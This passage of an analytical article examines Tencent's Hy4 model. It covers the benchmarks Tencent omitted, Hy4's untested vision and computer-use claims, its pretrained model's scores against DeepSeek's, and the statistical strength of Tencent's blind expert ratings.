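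In its defence, Tencent could cite OpenAI's conclusion in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with Python tasks screened by human reviewers, was no longer useful. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's two main reasons were that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the automatic tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

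These faults are more serious than saturation. If the answers were in a model's training data, its score overstates its ability at any level, not just near 100 percent. If the checks reject correct work, the highest fair score is below 100 percent, and differences between models near that limit may mainly reflect how well their answers happen to fit the checks. OpenAI's findings are therefore a good reason to leave out SWE-bench Verified.

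Neither OpenAI's judgment nor saturation explains why Tencent dropped SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. OpenAI was judging a different set of tasks, and did so six months before Tencent reported the preview's scores on these two tests in August. The preview's download page links both tests to public leaderboards, along with GPQA Diamond, DeepSWE and SkillsBench. A test with a third of its tasks unsolved in August didn't become saturated by November.

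Tencent also continued to publish results on much older tests. On 18 November, three days before the Reddit session, it released Hy4 Base with a table that includes MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, and the saturated ARC-Challenge. Hy4 Base scored 91.6 percent on MMLU, according to Local Model Watch. Developers often use such tests for pretrained models, which can't yet work as agents, but including them shows that saturation alone doesn't normally stop Tencent from publishing a score.

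#### What Tencent gains and loses by leaving them out

Tasks in new benchmarks are less likely to have leaked into training data, and hard ones can separate models that look identical on older tests. On Agents' Last Exam, for example, the preview and GPT-6 Astra are 36.5 points apart. Tencent could have made Hy4 look much closer to the closed models by comparing them on GPQA Diamond.

New tests can also contain undiscovered errors, like those the maintainers of Terminal-Bench fixed in version 2.1. Fewer outside testers have run new tests, so readers have fewer scores to check a company's figures against.

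The most important missing result is a direct comparison with the preview. Tencent says more training made the final version better. Running both versions on SWE-bench Pro under identical settings would have shown how much the extra training improved the model's programming. It would also have extended the August comparison with Kimi K3.

A saturated test still has some use here because it can reveal a decline. Training a model heavily for one kind of work can make it worse at another. Anyone using Hy4 for science would have had good reason to worry if it had scored 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, but would have learned almost nothing new from a score of 93 percent.

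The team's remark about leaderboards concerns training for benchmarks, which is a separate issue from publishing scores. Refusing to train a model specifically to score well on a benchmark is sensible, because such training can raise the score without making the model more useful. But Tencent could still run the test once at the end and publish the result, which would be more informative because nobody had tried to raise it.

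People outside Tencent can't run its unpublished internal tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro or check whether the grading favours Hy4's style, so for them these tests don't replace public benchmark scores. The internal tests may still be closer to real work than GPQA Diamond is, and they may well be the best guide for Tencent's own engineers. The August model card had a "Benchmark Appendix" for public scores. If Tencent had repeated those tests on the final model and published the results with the harness and time limits, readers could have measured the improvement themselves.

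## Image understanding and computer use

Hy4 can read images and operate programs through their windows and menus. Neither Tencent's launch release nor the press reports on the launch give scores for these abilities. The preview accepted only text, so there are no earlier scores either.

Tencent says Hy4 can do fine-grained image processing, analyze complex charts and reason mathematically from images. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) also lists reading documents, reasoning across several images and carrying out tasks that span several programs. TechNode added video understanding when the weights came out. Neither Tencent nor TechNode gives figures for how well Hy4 does any of these things.

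The only published comparison of Hy4's vision with other models is Tencent's own, and it is unfavourable. *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (Chen, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidx, reports that Tencent acknowledges in its technical blog that Hy4 is still well behind the best closed models. Tencent says the gap is especially large in some areas, including visual question answering, based on difficult tests it built itself. In visual question answering tests, a model answers a question about a picture, and a grader compares its answer with the correct one.

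The admission is credible because companies rarely advertise their weaknesses, even though nobody outside Tencent can check the tests. The admission is also consistent with Tencent's main claim, which concerns only open-weight models. No published test compares Hy4's vision with that of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen3.8 Max.

### How Hy4 works with an image

Hy4 can lose small details when its vision part converts an image for the language part. If someone photographs a whole room and asks for the serial number on a device in the corner, the digits may be too small for it to read.

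凤凰网 reports that Hy4 can combine image input with reasoning and tool calls. A model with image tools can crop and enlarge a corner of a photograph, then examine it again. It can also read the values off a chart and run a short program to do the arithmetic.

As on Humanity's Last Exam, scores with and without tools aren't comparable, since a model that can enlarge an image has an easier test.

As examples of the new ability, Chen says users can upload a casual photo and have Hy4 work out where it was taken and verify the answer, or turn a picture from a textbook into a web page that explains the subject in 3D. Locating photos would make a good test because each answer is either right or wrong, but testers would first have to remove the GPS coordinates that photo files often contain.

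### What a vision score would measure

"Image understanding" covers several skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

CharXiv is a widely used public test of questions about charts from scientific papers. Some questions only require finding something printed on the chart, such as an axis label. Others require comparison, such as which of six curves falls fastest. A language model marks each answer against the correct one. The comparison questions are harder and closer to what Tencent means by "complex chart analysis", and a single average across both kinds could hide a weakness on them.

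**Mathematics from images.** MathVision uses competition problems with diagrams, and the model must give the final answer. A model can answer wrongly because it misread the diagram or because it made a mistake in the mathematics. Testers can separate the two by describing the diagram in words and asking again. This would be informative for Hy4 because its reasoning ability comes from its language part, which has had far more training than the new vision part.

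**Fine detail.** V\*Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, such as the colour of a distant pedestrian's bag. Guessing earns some points. Enlarging part of the image helps a great deal, so this benchmark is the clearest test of whether Hy4 uses its image tools well.

**Turning images into code.** Design2Code gives a model a screenshot of a web page, and the model writes code to reproduce it. A program displays the result and compares its text, layout and colours with the original. Because the comparison covers only appearance, a page can score highly even if its buttons do nothing. Tencent says the interfaces Hy4 builds are "fully functional" as well as polished, but Design2Code doesn't test whether they work.

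### Operating a computer

An agent that uses a graphical interface looks at the screen, finds the right button or menu, and clicks, scrolls or types. It then looks again to see what changed, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. The preview could already work in a command line, which doesn't require vision.

To train the new skill, Tencent set up a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can make mistakes without doing damage. DoNews reports that the sandbox contained hundreds of applications for the model to practise on repeatedly. Tencent also trained Hy4 specifically on the 3D modelling program Blender, the game engines Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot, and CAD software, which engineers use for technical drawings.

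Professional programs of this kind are hard to operate by sight because they crowd many small icons onto one screen. In the ScreenSpot-Pro test, the model receives a screenshot of such a program and an instruction, and must indicate the point to click. It gets credit if the point is inside the correct button or menu item. The test includes Blender and CAD programs, so a score on it would show directly how well Tencent's special training worked.

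OSWorld tests whether an agent can complete a whole task, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, rather than just find a button. The agent works on a virtual computer with ordinary applications, and a script then checks the final state of the files or settings, as in Toolathlon. Errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent performs each step correctly 98 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 10-step task about 82 percent of the time and a 50-step task about 36 percent.

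The preview averaged 141 seconds per step in Li and colleagues' terminal test. If the final version were as slow at operating a screen, 50 clicks would take nearly two hours.

### ifanr's tests

Zhang's review for ifanr, written with early access from Tencent, is the most detailed account of the new abilities in use. The table shows five tests that involved images, video, screenshots or computer use.

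| Hy4 received | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a room | A miniature version to explore in a browser | An interactive 3D room |
| A gameplay video of *Honor of Kings* | A web game with the same gameplay | A small playable game in 30 minutes |
| A video of a car factory simulation made with Claude Opus 5.5 | A copy of the simulation | A 3D simulation of a Tesla factory |
| A written description | A 20-second animated film of a rainy Tokyo crossing | A film in the requested style |
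| A written request and a computer with Blender | A 3D scene of Singapore as a garden city | A Blender file with about 4,550 objects |

Zhang doesn't mention any follow-up corrections in these five tests, whereas the bottle-shooting game and the copy of Flighty each needed a second round. Hy4 analysed the reference video for the bottle game frame by frame.

In WorkBuddy, Hy4 also takes screenshots of what it has made, looks for faults and revises the work, so a good first result may have gone through several internal drafts. This is an advantage over the preview, which could write code for a picture but couldn't look at the picture.

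#### The game made from a video

*Honor of Kings* is a mobile game in which two teams fight to destroy each other's base. From the video, Hy4 identified the type of game and its main elements, including the view from above, the on-screen joystick, the skill buttons at the lower right and the towers players must destroy. It then built a simplified version that runs in a web browser.

This is impressive for half an hour's work, but it doesn't prove that Hy4 learned the rules from the video. *Honor of Kings* is a Tencent game and one of the best known in China, and Tencent's game developers helped train Hy4. The model could have recognised the game and filled in the rest from what it learned in training. A video of an unknown game with unusual rules would have been a better test of visual understanding.

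A comparison with Claude on this task could also be misleading. Dotson reports that Anthropic has blocked Claude Opus 5.5 from helping people recreate video games. A refusal would therefore reflect Anthropic's policy rather than the model's ability.

#### The Singapore scene

Hy4 first checked which version of Blender was on the computer and whether the machine was powerful enough. It then built a scene of Singapore's Marina Bay and saved it as a normal Blender file that a designer could open and edit. Zhang found little to criticise.

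Hy4 built the scene mainly by writing scripts for Blender to run. This was sensible, because placing 4,550 objects by mouse at ten seconds each would take more than 12 hours, while a script can place hundreds of similar objects with a few lines of code. The test is therefore better evidence of programming skill than of the ability to find buttons and menus on a screen. The preview could also write scripts, so we can't tell how much the new abilities contributed unless we run the preview on the same request.

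#### Pelicans on bicycles

ifanr also asked for a realistic, interactive 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle, a popular informal test of how well a model can draw by writing code. Zhang judged the result, which took a single prompt, to be on a par with pictures from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. Hy4 also coped with stranger versions, including a bicycle riding a pelican. The variations are useful because a model may have seen many examples of the standard request in training.

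DoNews opened its review with a similar exercise, asking Hy4 to introduce its new features in a short cartoon. In the 15-second video, a cat examines a picture through a magnifying glass and then presses a button on a screen.

Both exercises began with a written request, so they mainly tested drawing. A model can draw an excellent pelican and still misread a chart.

### How far a few successes go

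ifanr's tests show that Hy4 can turn a photo or video into something that works. They can't show how often it succeeds. A model that failed 45 percent of such tasks would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting five out of five right. That calculation assumes that the reviewer picked the tasks at random and reported every result. Reviewers naturally prefer striking examples, which makes the true failure rate even harder to estimate.

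Most of ifanr's requests had no single correct answer, so a result could differ from the original in many ways and still look good. None of the five tests resembles a task like extracting exact figures from a scanned invoice, which leaves much less room for error.

The comparisons with closed models are also informal. Zhang compared the pelican with the kind of picture other models produce and didn't report a blind rating. In the factory test, Hy4 had a video of Claude's finished work to copy, which is easier than designing the simulation from scratch.

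Others can repeat some of this work because Zhang printed the full prompt for the Tokyo film. The prompt specifies the colours, the crowd's movement and the passing train, and requires the model to draw everything in code. A tester could give it to Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max several times each and have people rate the films blind.

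## The pretrained model compared with DeepSeek's

A pretrained model such as Hy4 Base has learned to predict the next token in a text. Developers train it on a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and it picks up facts, grammar and some ability to reason because these help it predict. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and rewards for completed tasks.

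Comparing two pretrained models shows how well each company handled the first stage of training. If the finished Hy4 beats a finished DeepSeek model, the cause could be better pretraining, better post-training or a more favourable harness. Tencent expanded both stages of training between August and November, as Chen reports for Zhidx, so even Hy4's improvement over its preview has no single explanation. The two stages aren't fully separate, because many developers now add exam-style questions and answers to the last part of pretraining.

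### Worked examples in the prompt

A pretrained model doesn't reliably answer questions. If the prompt is a quiz question, the model may continue with another one, since that is what often comes next on a web page. Testers therefore put a few solved questions before the real one, five of them in a "5-shot" test. When each solved question is followed by the letter of the right option, the model is most likely to follow the sixth question with a letter too.

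The examples show the model the expected format without changing its parameters. Their number, choice and wording can affect the score, so a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same prompt. Some tests use no examples ("0-shot"). This works well for multiple-choice questions, because the tester can check which option the model assigns the highest probability.

### Tencent's results

Tencent ran the tests and published the results on its model cards. Local Model Watch reproduced the knowledge, reasoning and mathematics scores in its article on Hy4, and its *Tencent Hy4-flashシリーズ公開* (2026) adds code and multilingual scores. The parameter counts for the DeepSeek models come from *deepseek v4*, a repost of DeepSeek's model card. Hy3 preview Base is the pretrained version of a model that Tencent released in April.

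The table is sorted by Hy4 Base's lead over V4-Pro-Base, the larger DeepSeek model. It covers only pretrained models, so the headings leave out "Base". Parameter counts are in billions.

| Test | Examples | Hy4 | Hy4 flash | Hy3 preview | DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hy4's lead over V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Total parameters* | | 770 | 224 | 295 | 284 | 1,600 | |
| *Used per token* | | 49 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 49 | |
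| Social IQa | 0 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 72.5 | 73.1 | +9.6 |
| SuperGPQA† | 5 | 62.7 | 57.8 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 54.8 | +7.9 |
| Chinese-SimpleQA† | 5 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 76.6 | +7.3 |
| U-MATH | 5 | 71.6 | 69.8 | 60.9 | 57.4 | 64.8 | +6.8 |
| SimpleQA | 5 | 57.2 | 37.5 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 52.1 | +5.1 |
| C³ | 0 | 82.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 78.3 | +4.1 |
| CMMLU† | 5 | 93.1 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.7 | +2.4 |
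| KOR-Bench | 3 | 57.6 | 54.7 | 54.6 | 53.4 | 55.4 | +2.2 |
| C-Eval† | 5 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 93.4 | +1.6 |
| AGIEval, Chinese† | 3 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 89.8 | +1.4 |
| AGIEval, English† | 3 | 79.3 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 78.2 | +1.1 |
| MMLU† | 5 | 91.6 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 91.1 | +0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro† | 5 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 65.8 | 68.6 | 73.4 | +0.5 |
| MMLU-Redux† | 5 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 90.2 | +0.4 |
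| PIQA | 4 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 84.9 | +0.4 |
| HellaSwag (3,000 questions) | 10 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 86.8 | +0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 97.3 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 97.0 | +0.3 |
| Belebele (5 languages)† | 5 | 95.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 95.2 | −0.2 |
| OCW Courses | 5 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 63.3 | 68.2 | −1.5 |
| MBPP-plus | 3 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 79.1 | −5.1 |
| BigCodeBench (full set) | 0 | 47.9 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 57.5 | −9.6 |

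The dagger marks tests scored by macro-averaged accuracy, which is the average of the scores for each subject. A small subject therefore counts as much as a large one. If a model gets 50 percent on 100 law questions and 90 percent on 900 history questions, its macro average is 70 percent, although it answered 86 percent of the questions correctly overall.

Hy4 Base leads on 17 of the 21 tests. It also scored 88.1 on INCLUDE, a set of multilingual exam questions about regional knowledge, compared with 82.8 for Hy4 flash Base.

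### Large and small leads

Hy4 Base leads V4-Pro-Base by more than 4 points on six tests. Each test has roughly a thousand questions or more, so none of these leads is likely to be due to chance.

Three of the six benchmarks mainly test knowledge. SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from 285 fields, including many that other exams leave out, such as agriculture and light industry. SimpleQA tests short facts that are easy to check but hard to remember, and Chinese-SimpleQA does the same in Chinese. U-MATH has university mathematics problems, C³ tests reading comprehension in Chinese, and Social IQa has questions about what people are likely to feel or do in everyday situations.

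Hy4 Base leads by 2.4 points or less on 11 other tests. Some of these small leads are probably real. CMMLU, a broad exam in Chinese, has more than 11,000 questions, so the 2.4-point lead there is well beyond chance. The 2.2-point lead on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with invented rules and depends little on factual knowledge, is more doubtful because it is only slightly more than the standard error of the difference.

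The two models score almost the same on MMLU and its two variants. MMLU-Pro has harder questions with up to ten options instead of four, and MMLU-Redux corrects errors in the original. Hy4 Base tends to lead by more in Chinese, by 2.4 points on CMMLU compared with 0.5 on MMLU, and by 7.3 on Chinese-SimpleQA compared with 5.1 on SimpleQA. A customer who works only in English can therefore expect a smaller advantage than the 17 wins suggest.

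### Weak results in programming

V4-Pro-Base leads on four tests, but two of those leads are too small to mean much. On Belebele, a reading test, it leads by 0.2 points. On OCW Courses, a set of only 272 questions from university science courses, its 1.5-point lead amounts to about four questions.

The other two are the programming tests. In MBPP-plus, models write short Python functions, and each function is checked on many inputs. Hy4 Base scored 5.1 points below V4-Pro-Base and 3.4 below Tencent's own Hy3 preview Base, which is less than half the size of Hy4 Base. The test has just under 400 problems, so the standard error of the difference is about 3 points and neither gap is conclusive.

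BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks in which the model must write Python code that uses software libraries, for example to analyse data or draw a chart. Hy4 Base came last of the five models, almost 10 points behind V4-Pro-Base and 11 behind Hy4 flash Base, and these gaps are far larger than chance would produce.

Tencent's largest model is unlikely to be so much worse at programming than its smallest, and the test format may explain part of the gap. Tencent gave the models no worked examples on BigCodeBench, and a pretrained model that writes a correct function can still fail if it then adds an explanation or starts another function that breaks the program. On MBPP-plus, where Tencent gave the models three examples, Hy4 Base and Hy4 flash Base scored almost the same. Running BigCodeBench again with a few examples would show whether the format contributed to the gap.

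### How the scores relate to size

Hy4 Base and V4-Pro-Base both use 49 billion parameters per token, so they need a similar amount of computation to process a text. But V4-Pro-Base has more than twice as many parameters in total, and since models store facts in their parameters, it should do better on tests of factual recall. Hy4 Base nevertheless leads on both SimpleQA tests, which is the most impressive result in the table, provided the questions didn't leak into its training data.

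Each company's larger model scores much higher on SimpleQA than its smaller one. DeepSeek's score rises from 31.3 to 52.1, and Tencent's rises from 26.4 for Hy3 preview Base to 57.2 for Hy4 Base. On MMLU, the gains are only 1.4 points for DeepSeek and 4.1 for Tencent. A fairly small model can hold the common textbook knowledge that MMLU tests, while the obscure facts in SimpleQA require a larger model or better training.

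Hy4 flash Base is a partial exception, because it has fewer parameters than Hy3 preview Base but scores 11 points higher on SimpleQA. About 64 billion of its parameters belong to Engram, a memory in which the model looks up information using short sequences of words. Engram may help the model recall facts with little computation, but Tencent also changed other parts of the design and probably the training data.

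The two small models use a similar number of parameters per token, 12 billion for Hy4 flash Base and 13 billion for V4-Flash-Base. Tencent's model scores higher on 15 of the 21 tests, with its largest lead, 12.4 points, on U-MATH. It trails on the other six, including MMLU and MBPP-plus. Tencent's advantage in pretraining therefore isn't limited to its largest model.

### DeepSeek's own figures

Tencent could have lowered DeepSeek's scores by choosing a poor prompt. DeepSeek published its own results for both models, so we can check for this on six tests where both companies included five examples in the prompt.

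| Test | V4-Flash-Base, tested by Tencent | V4-Flash-Base, tested by DeepSeek | V4-Pro-Base, tested by Tencent | V4-Pro-Base, tested by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.7 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.6 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 88.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| C-Eval | 91.9 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| CMMLU | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| SuperGPQA | 52.5 | 46.5 | 54.8 | 53.9 |

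Tencent's and DeepSeek's scores agree to within a point in eleven of the twelve pairs. In the twelfth, Tencent scored DeepSeek's small model 6 points higher on SuperGPQA than DeepSeek did. These results show no sign that Tencent treated DeepSeek unfairly, which makes this comparison more trustworthy than the August score on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The figures also show that the smallest leads mean little. With DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro-Base would be 0.2 points ahead of Hy4 Base on MMLU-Redux instead of 0.4 behind, but Hy4 Base's lead on SuperGPQA would grow from 7.9 to 8.8 points.

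This check covers only knowledge tests. DeepSeek's score of 55.2 for V4-Pro-Base isn't comparable with Tencent's 52.1 on the factual test SimpleQA, because DeepSeek used 25 examples and a corrected version of the test, SimpleQA Verified.

### Test questions in the training data

Training data collected from the web can easily include benchmark questions and their answers. Developers try to prevent this by deleting documents that share long runs of words with known tests. This catches exact copies but can miss translations, paraphrases and forum discussions of a question.

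The risk of leakage is greatest for old tests. ARC-Challenge dates from 2018, HellaSwag and Social IQa from 2019, and MMLU from 2020. SimpleQA, U-MATH and SuperGPQA are from 2024 and 2025, which still left enough time for copies to spread before Tencent trained Hy4. Leakage could have raised DeepSeek's scores too, so it distorts the comparison only if one company's data contained more of the questions. Hy4 Base is the newer model, so there was more time for the questions to get into its training data.

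On Social IQa, all three Tencent models score above 80 and both DeepSeek models score about 73, regardless of size. Hy3 preview Base beats V4-Pro-Base by 7.4 points despite using fewer than half as many parameters per token. Something in Tencent's training data or test format probably suits this test, so the scores are weak evidence of which model understands people better. The advantage need not come from leaked test questions, because Social IQa includes more than 30,000 practice questions that developers may legitimately use.

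*Hy4，很好，很腾讯* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that older Hunyuan models climbed rankings through contaminated training data but that Hy4 preview did not. It gives no test results to support either claim. A better test would be to rewrite the benchmark questions with new names and numbers, or to write new ones about events after the training data ends. If Hy4 Base's score then dropped sharply and V4-Pro-Base's did not, that would suggest Hy4 Base had memorised answers.

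### Missing rivals

Local Model Watch shortened Tencent's table by leaving out some models and the image-test rows. None of the five remaining models comes from Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba, so these scores don't show where Hy4 Base ranks among open-weight models in general. The two DeepSeek models are also older than V4.1 Flash, so Hy4 Base's lead is over DeepSeek's previous generation.

### Why a lead may not carry over to agent work

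An agent's task may take a hundred steps, while an exam question needs only one answer. The agent must call tools in the right format, notice its mistakes and decide when to stop. Models learn most of these skills in post-training, so a company with the weaker pretrained model can still produce the better agent.

In programming, a pretrained model can rank very differently from its finished version. Hy4 Base came last on BigCodeBench, but the finished Hy4 reportedly has the best score of any Chinese model on FrontierCode 2.0. Hy4 flash is another example. According to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯发布Hy4 flash* (2026), Tencent trained it partly on Hy4's own output (distillation) and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make its answers about half as long. In Tencent's internal tests, it then scored slightly higher than Hy4 preview, which uses four times as many parameters per token.

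According to the Huxiu commentary, the preview has a similar imbalance. Its gains over Hy3 were much larger in tool use and software engineering, which respond well to reinforcement learning, than on HorizonMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

Knowledge is the part of Hy4 Base's lead most likely to survive post-training, which adds relatively few new facts. It should help Hy4 most when it has to answer from memory, and less when models can search the web for facts they don't know.

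## Blind ratings by engineers and finance professionals

Tencent had professionals rate its Hy4 models' finished work in two blind evaluations. In August it published ratings of Hy4 preview on engineering tasks, and in November it published ratings of the final Hy4 on financial tasks.

| | Engineering study | Finance study |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 28 August | 4 November |
| Tencent's model | Hy4 preview | Hy4 |
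| Raters | 163 Tencent experts | 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside Tencent |
| Tasks | 203 | 579 |
| Highest possible score | 4 | Not stated in the launch release |
| Average scores | Hy4 preview 2.99, Kimi K3 2.94, GLM-5.3 2.92 | Hy4 3.04, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 2.97, Kimi K3.1 Pro 2.68, GLM-5.3 2.68 |
| Wins, ties and losses | Published | Not in the launch release |

Tencent writes on the preview's model card that the engineers saw the models' outputs side by side. Small differences are easier to notice this way than when each output is scored alone. The card doesn't define the scores, so a 3 could mean that the work is ready to use or that it still needs corrections.

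The Hy team ran the finance study with Tencent Financial Technology, another part of the company. Tencent says about 70 percent of the professionals had more than five years' experience in the industry.

Averages from different studies aren't comparable. The same model, GLM-5.3, scored 2.92 on the engineering tasks and 2.68 on the financial ones. Hy4's 3.04 in the finance study therefore isn't evidence that it improved on the preview's 2.99 in the engineering study. The finance study didn't include the preview, and Tencent's evidence of progress in finance comes from a separate test, iRaB.

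### Was the lead in engineering due to chance?

Tencent gave the wins, ties and losses as percentages, from which we can recover the number of tasks.

| Hy4 preview compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses | Lead in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95 (46.8%) | 26 (12.8%) | 82 (40.4%) | 0.07 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 (51.2%) | 16 (7.9%) | 83 (40.9%) | 0.05 |

All six of Tencent's percentages correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 203. Only about one in five percentages with one decimal place does, so Tencent probably counted one verdict per task.

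A sign test can then check whether the leads might be luck. It leaves out ties and treats each remaining task as a coin toss, as if the two models were equally good. For n such tasks, the difference between wins and losses has a standard deviation of √n. Dividing the actual difference by √n gives z. By the usual standard, a lead is distinguishable from chance if z is at least 1.96, because equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time.

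For GLM-5.3, z = (95 − 82)/√177 = 13/√177 ≈ 0.98. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 33 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.33). For Kimi K3, z = (104 − 83)/√187 = 21/√187 ≈ 1.54, and a difference at least this large would occur about 12 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.12). If each task had one verdict, neither lead is distinguishable from chance.

With the same number of ties, the preview would have needed about 102 wins and 75 losses to pass the test against GLM-5.3, and about 107 wins and 80 losses against Kimi K3. At the same win rate, Tencent would have needed about 330 tasks to establish the preview's lead over Kimi K3 and about 820 to establish its lead over GLM-5.3.

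The average scores lead to the same conclusion. If the raters gave whole points, every win or loss was by at least one point, and the difference between two models' scores on a task had a standard deviation of at least 0.93. Over 203 tasks, the standard error of the average difference is then at least 0.065. The 0.07 lead over GLM-5.3 is at most about one standard error, and the 0.05 lead over Kimi K3 is less than one.

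The preview won more often against Kimi K3 than against GLM-5.3, but its average lead over Kimi K3 was smaller. Because scores were whole points, the preview must have lost to Kimi K3 by more, on average, than it won by. Someone who mainly wants to avoid bad failures might therefore choose Kimi K3, even though the preview won more of the comparisons.

Jing Daily's *Tencent touts new AI model it claims outperforms Z.AI, Moonshot* calls the preview's margin slim, but the sign test doesn't show that the models are equally good. Excluding ties, the results are consistent with the preview winning about 46 to 61 percent of tasks against GLM-5.3. It could be slightly worse or clearly better, but it is unlikely to be far behind on work like this. That fits Tencent's claim that the preview belongs in the top tier of open-source models.

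The preview did far worse against both rivals in the outside run of Terminal-Bench 2.1 than in the engineering study, but both results could be right. Terminal-Bench has time limits, while a rater who sees only the finished work has no reason to mark a model down for taking 20 minutes instead of 10. The engineering study may show how good the preview's work is when the user is willing to wait.

### How much the finance scores support

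In the finance study, Hy4 led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 0.07 points and both Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 by 0.36. The 0.07-point lead equals the preview's lead over GLM-5.3 in August. The finance study probably had a maximum score of 4, since Tencent's August study and a similar July study of Hy3 did.

If scores vary as much as they did in the engineering study, where the standard deviation was 0.93, the standard error of the difference between two models over 579 tasks would be 0.93/√579, or about 0.039. Hy4's lead over DeepSeek would be 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its lead over each of the other two models would be more than nine standard errors.

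The larger lead, 0.36 points, would hold up even if the study were much less precise. If the raters had seen each model on a different quarter of the tasks, and each model's scores had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would rise to about 0.12, and the lead would still be three standard errors. How Hy4 compares with DeepSeek is much less certain. If the two are nearly equal, that would be a better result for DeepSeek, because its model uses far fewer parameters per token.

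To repeat the sign test, we would need Hy4's wins, ties and losses against each rival, counted once per task. If a tenth of the 579 tasks were ties, Hy4 would pass the test against DeepSeek with about 283 wins and 238 losses.

Tencent would also have to say how it divided the tasks among the raters. If one person rates several tasks, the verdicts aren't fully independent, because someone who dislikes long reports may mark down a wordy model every time. If each task had one rater, each professional would have rated 2.7 tasks on average. Having each person rate several tasks multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's verdicts. If ρ were 0.2, the variance would grow by 34 percent, and Hy4's lead over DeepSeek would fall from 1.8 standard errors to about 1.6.

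Having several people rate the same outputs would help too. If experienced analysts often disagreed about which of two reports was better, a lead of 0.07 might come more from who rated which task than from differences between the models.

### Tencent's influence on the results

More tasks reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct a bias. If Tencent ran Kimi K3.1 Pro with a poor setting, for example, Kimi's score would be just as far too low on 5,790 tasks as on 579. Tencent didn't name the harness in the launch release. If it was WorkBuddy, Hy4 had an advantage.

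IntuitionLabs points out that Tencent controlled the raters, the tasks and the scoring rules in the August study. Tencent had also built the preview's training data with its own software engineers, game developers, finance analysts and security experts, based on their daily work. The raters were Tencent engineers. Even if none of them had helped with the training data, they probably share habits with the colleagues who did, such as how to organise code or how much to explain. A model trained on those habits could please Tencent's engineers more than it would please engineers elsewhere.

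Some raters may recognize a model even with its name hidden. For example, an engineer who uses a Tencent model in CodeBuddy every day may know its style. Asking raters to guess which model wrote each output after they score it would show how well the blinding worked.

The finance study is better in this respect, because 72 percent of the raters were outside professionals. If the other 60 worked for Tencent and everyone rated the same number of tasks, those 60 would have had to favour Hy4 by an average of 1.3 points to produce its whole lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which is implausible on a four-point scale. But a preference of 0.25 points would be enough to produce the lead over DeepSeek. Publishing the outside professionals' scores separately would remove this doubt.

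Using outside raters doesn't solve the problem that Hy4 was trained on tasks similar to those in the study. Tencent trained it on thousands of financial workspaces and tens of thousands of tasks drawn from real situations, covering fund research, securities analysis, quantitative investment, asset allocation, corporate finance, tax and accounting, according to DoNews' *Hy4发布，我们让它写了份腾讯研报* (2026). Tencent also chose the study's 579 tasks, which came from real financial work too.

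This could have helped Hy4 in two ways. If the test tasks closely resembled particular training tasks, Hy4 could have reproduced what it had learned without being able to handle new cases. If the test tasks only covered the same professions as the training tasks, the advantage is legitimate, because customers in those professions benefit too. Even then, the result would not show that Hy4 beats Kimi K3.1 Pro at analysis in general. Tencent could distinguish between the two explanations by testing Hy4 on tasks from financial firms that contributed nothing to its training.

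Tencent has a commercial interest in the ratings. Two months before the study came out, it launched an edition of WorkBuddy for insurers, asset managers and banks, with more than 80 specialised assistants and skills, as 大河财立方's *腾讯推出WorkBuddy金融版！聚焦保险、资管、银行三大板块* (2026) reports. This interest is a reason to want to see the tasks and individual scores, though it doesn't make the ratings false.

#### The missing closed models

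The published finance results include no closed models. According to DoNews, the benchmark chart Tencent released at launch did include the closed models GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, and Hy4 was some way behind both.

Tencent doesn't make clear whether the finance professionals rated any closed models. It calls Hy4 "the top-performing open-source model" in the study, which would be natural wording if a closed model had scored higher. But it also says Hy4 had the highest overall score, which suggests that the professionals rated only the four models in the published results.

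DoNews concludes from the scores that Hy4 is the best financial model most of its readers can conveniently use. That may be reasonable in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services, but the study also leaves out Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. A bank in London or Singapore that can choose among all these models can't tell from the study how much quality it would give up by choosing Hy4.

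### What people notice and programs miss

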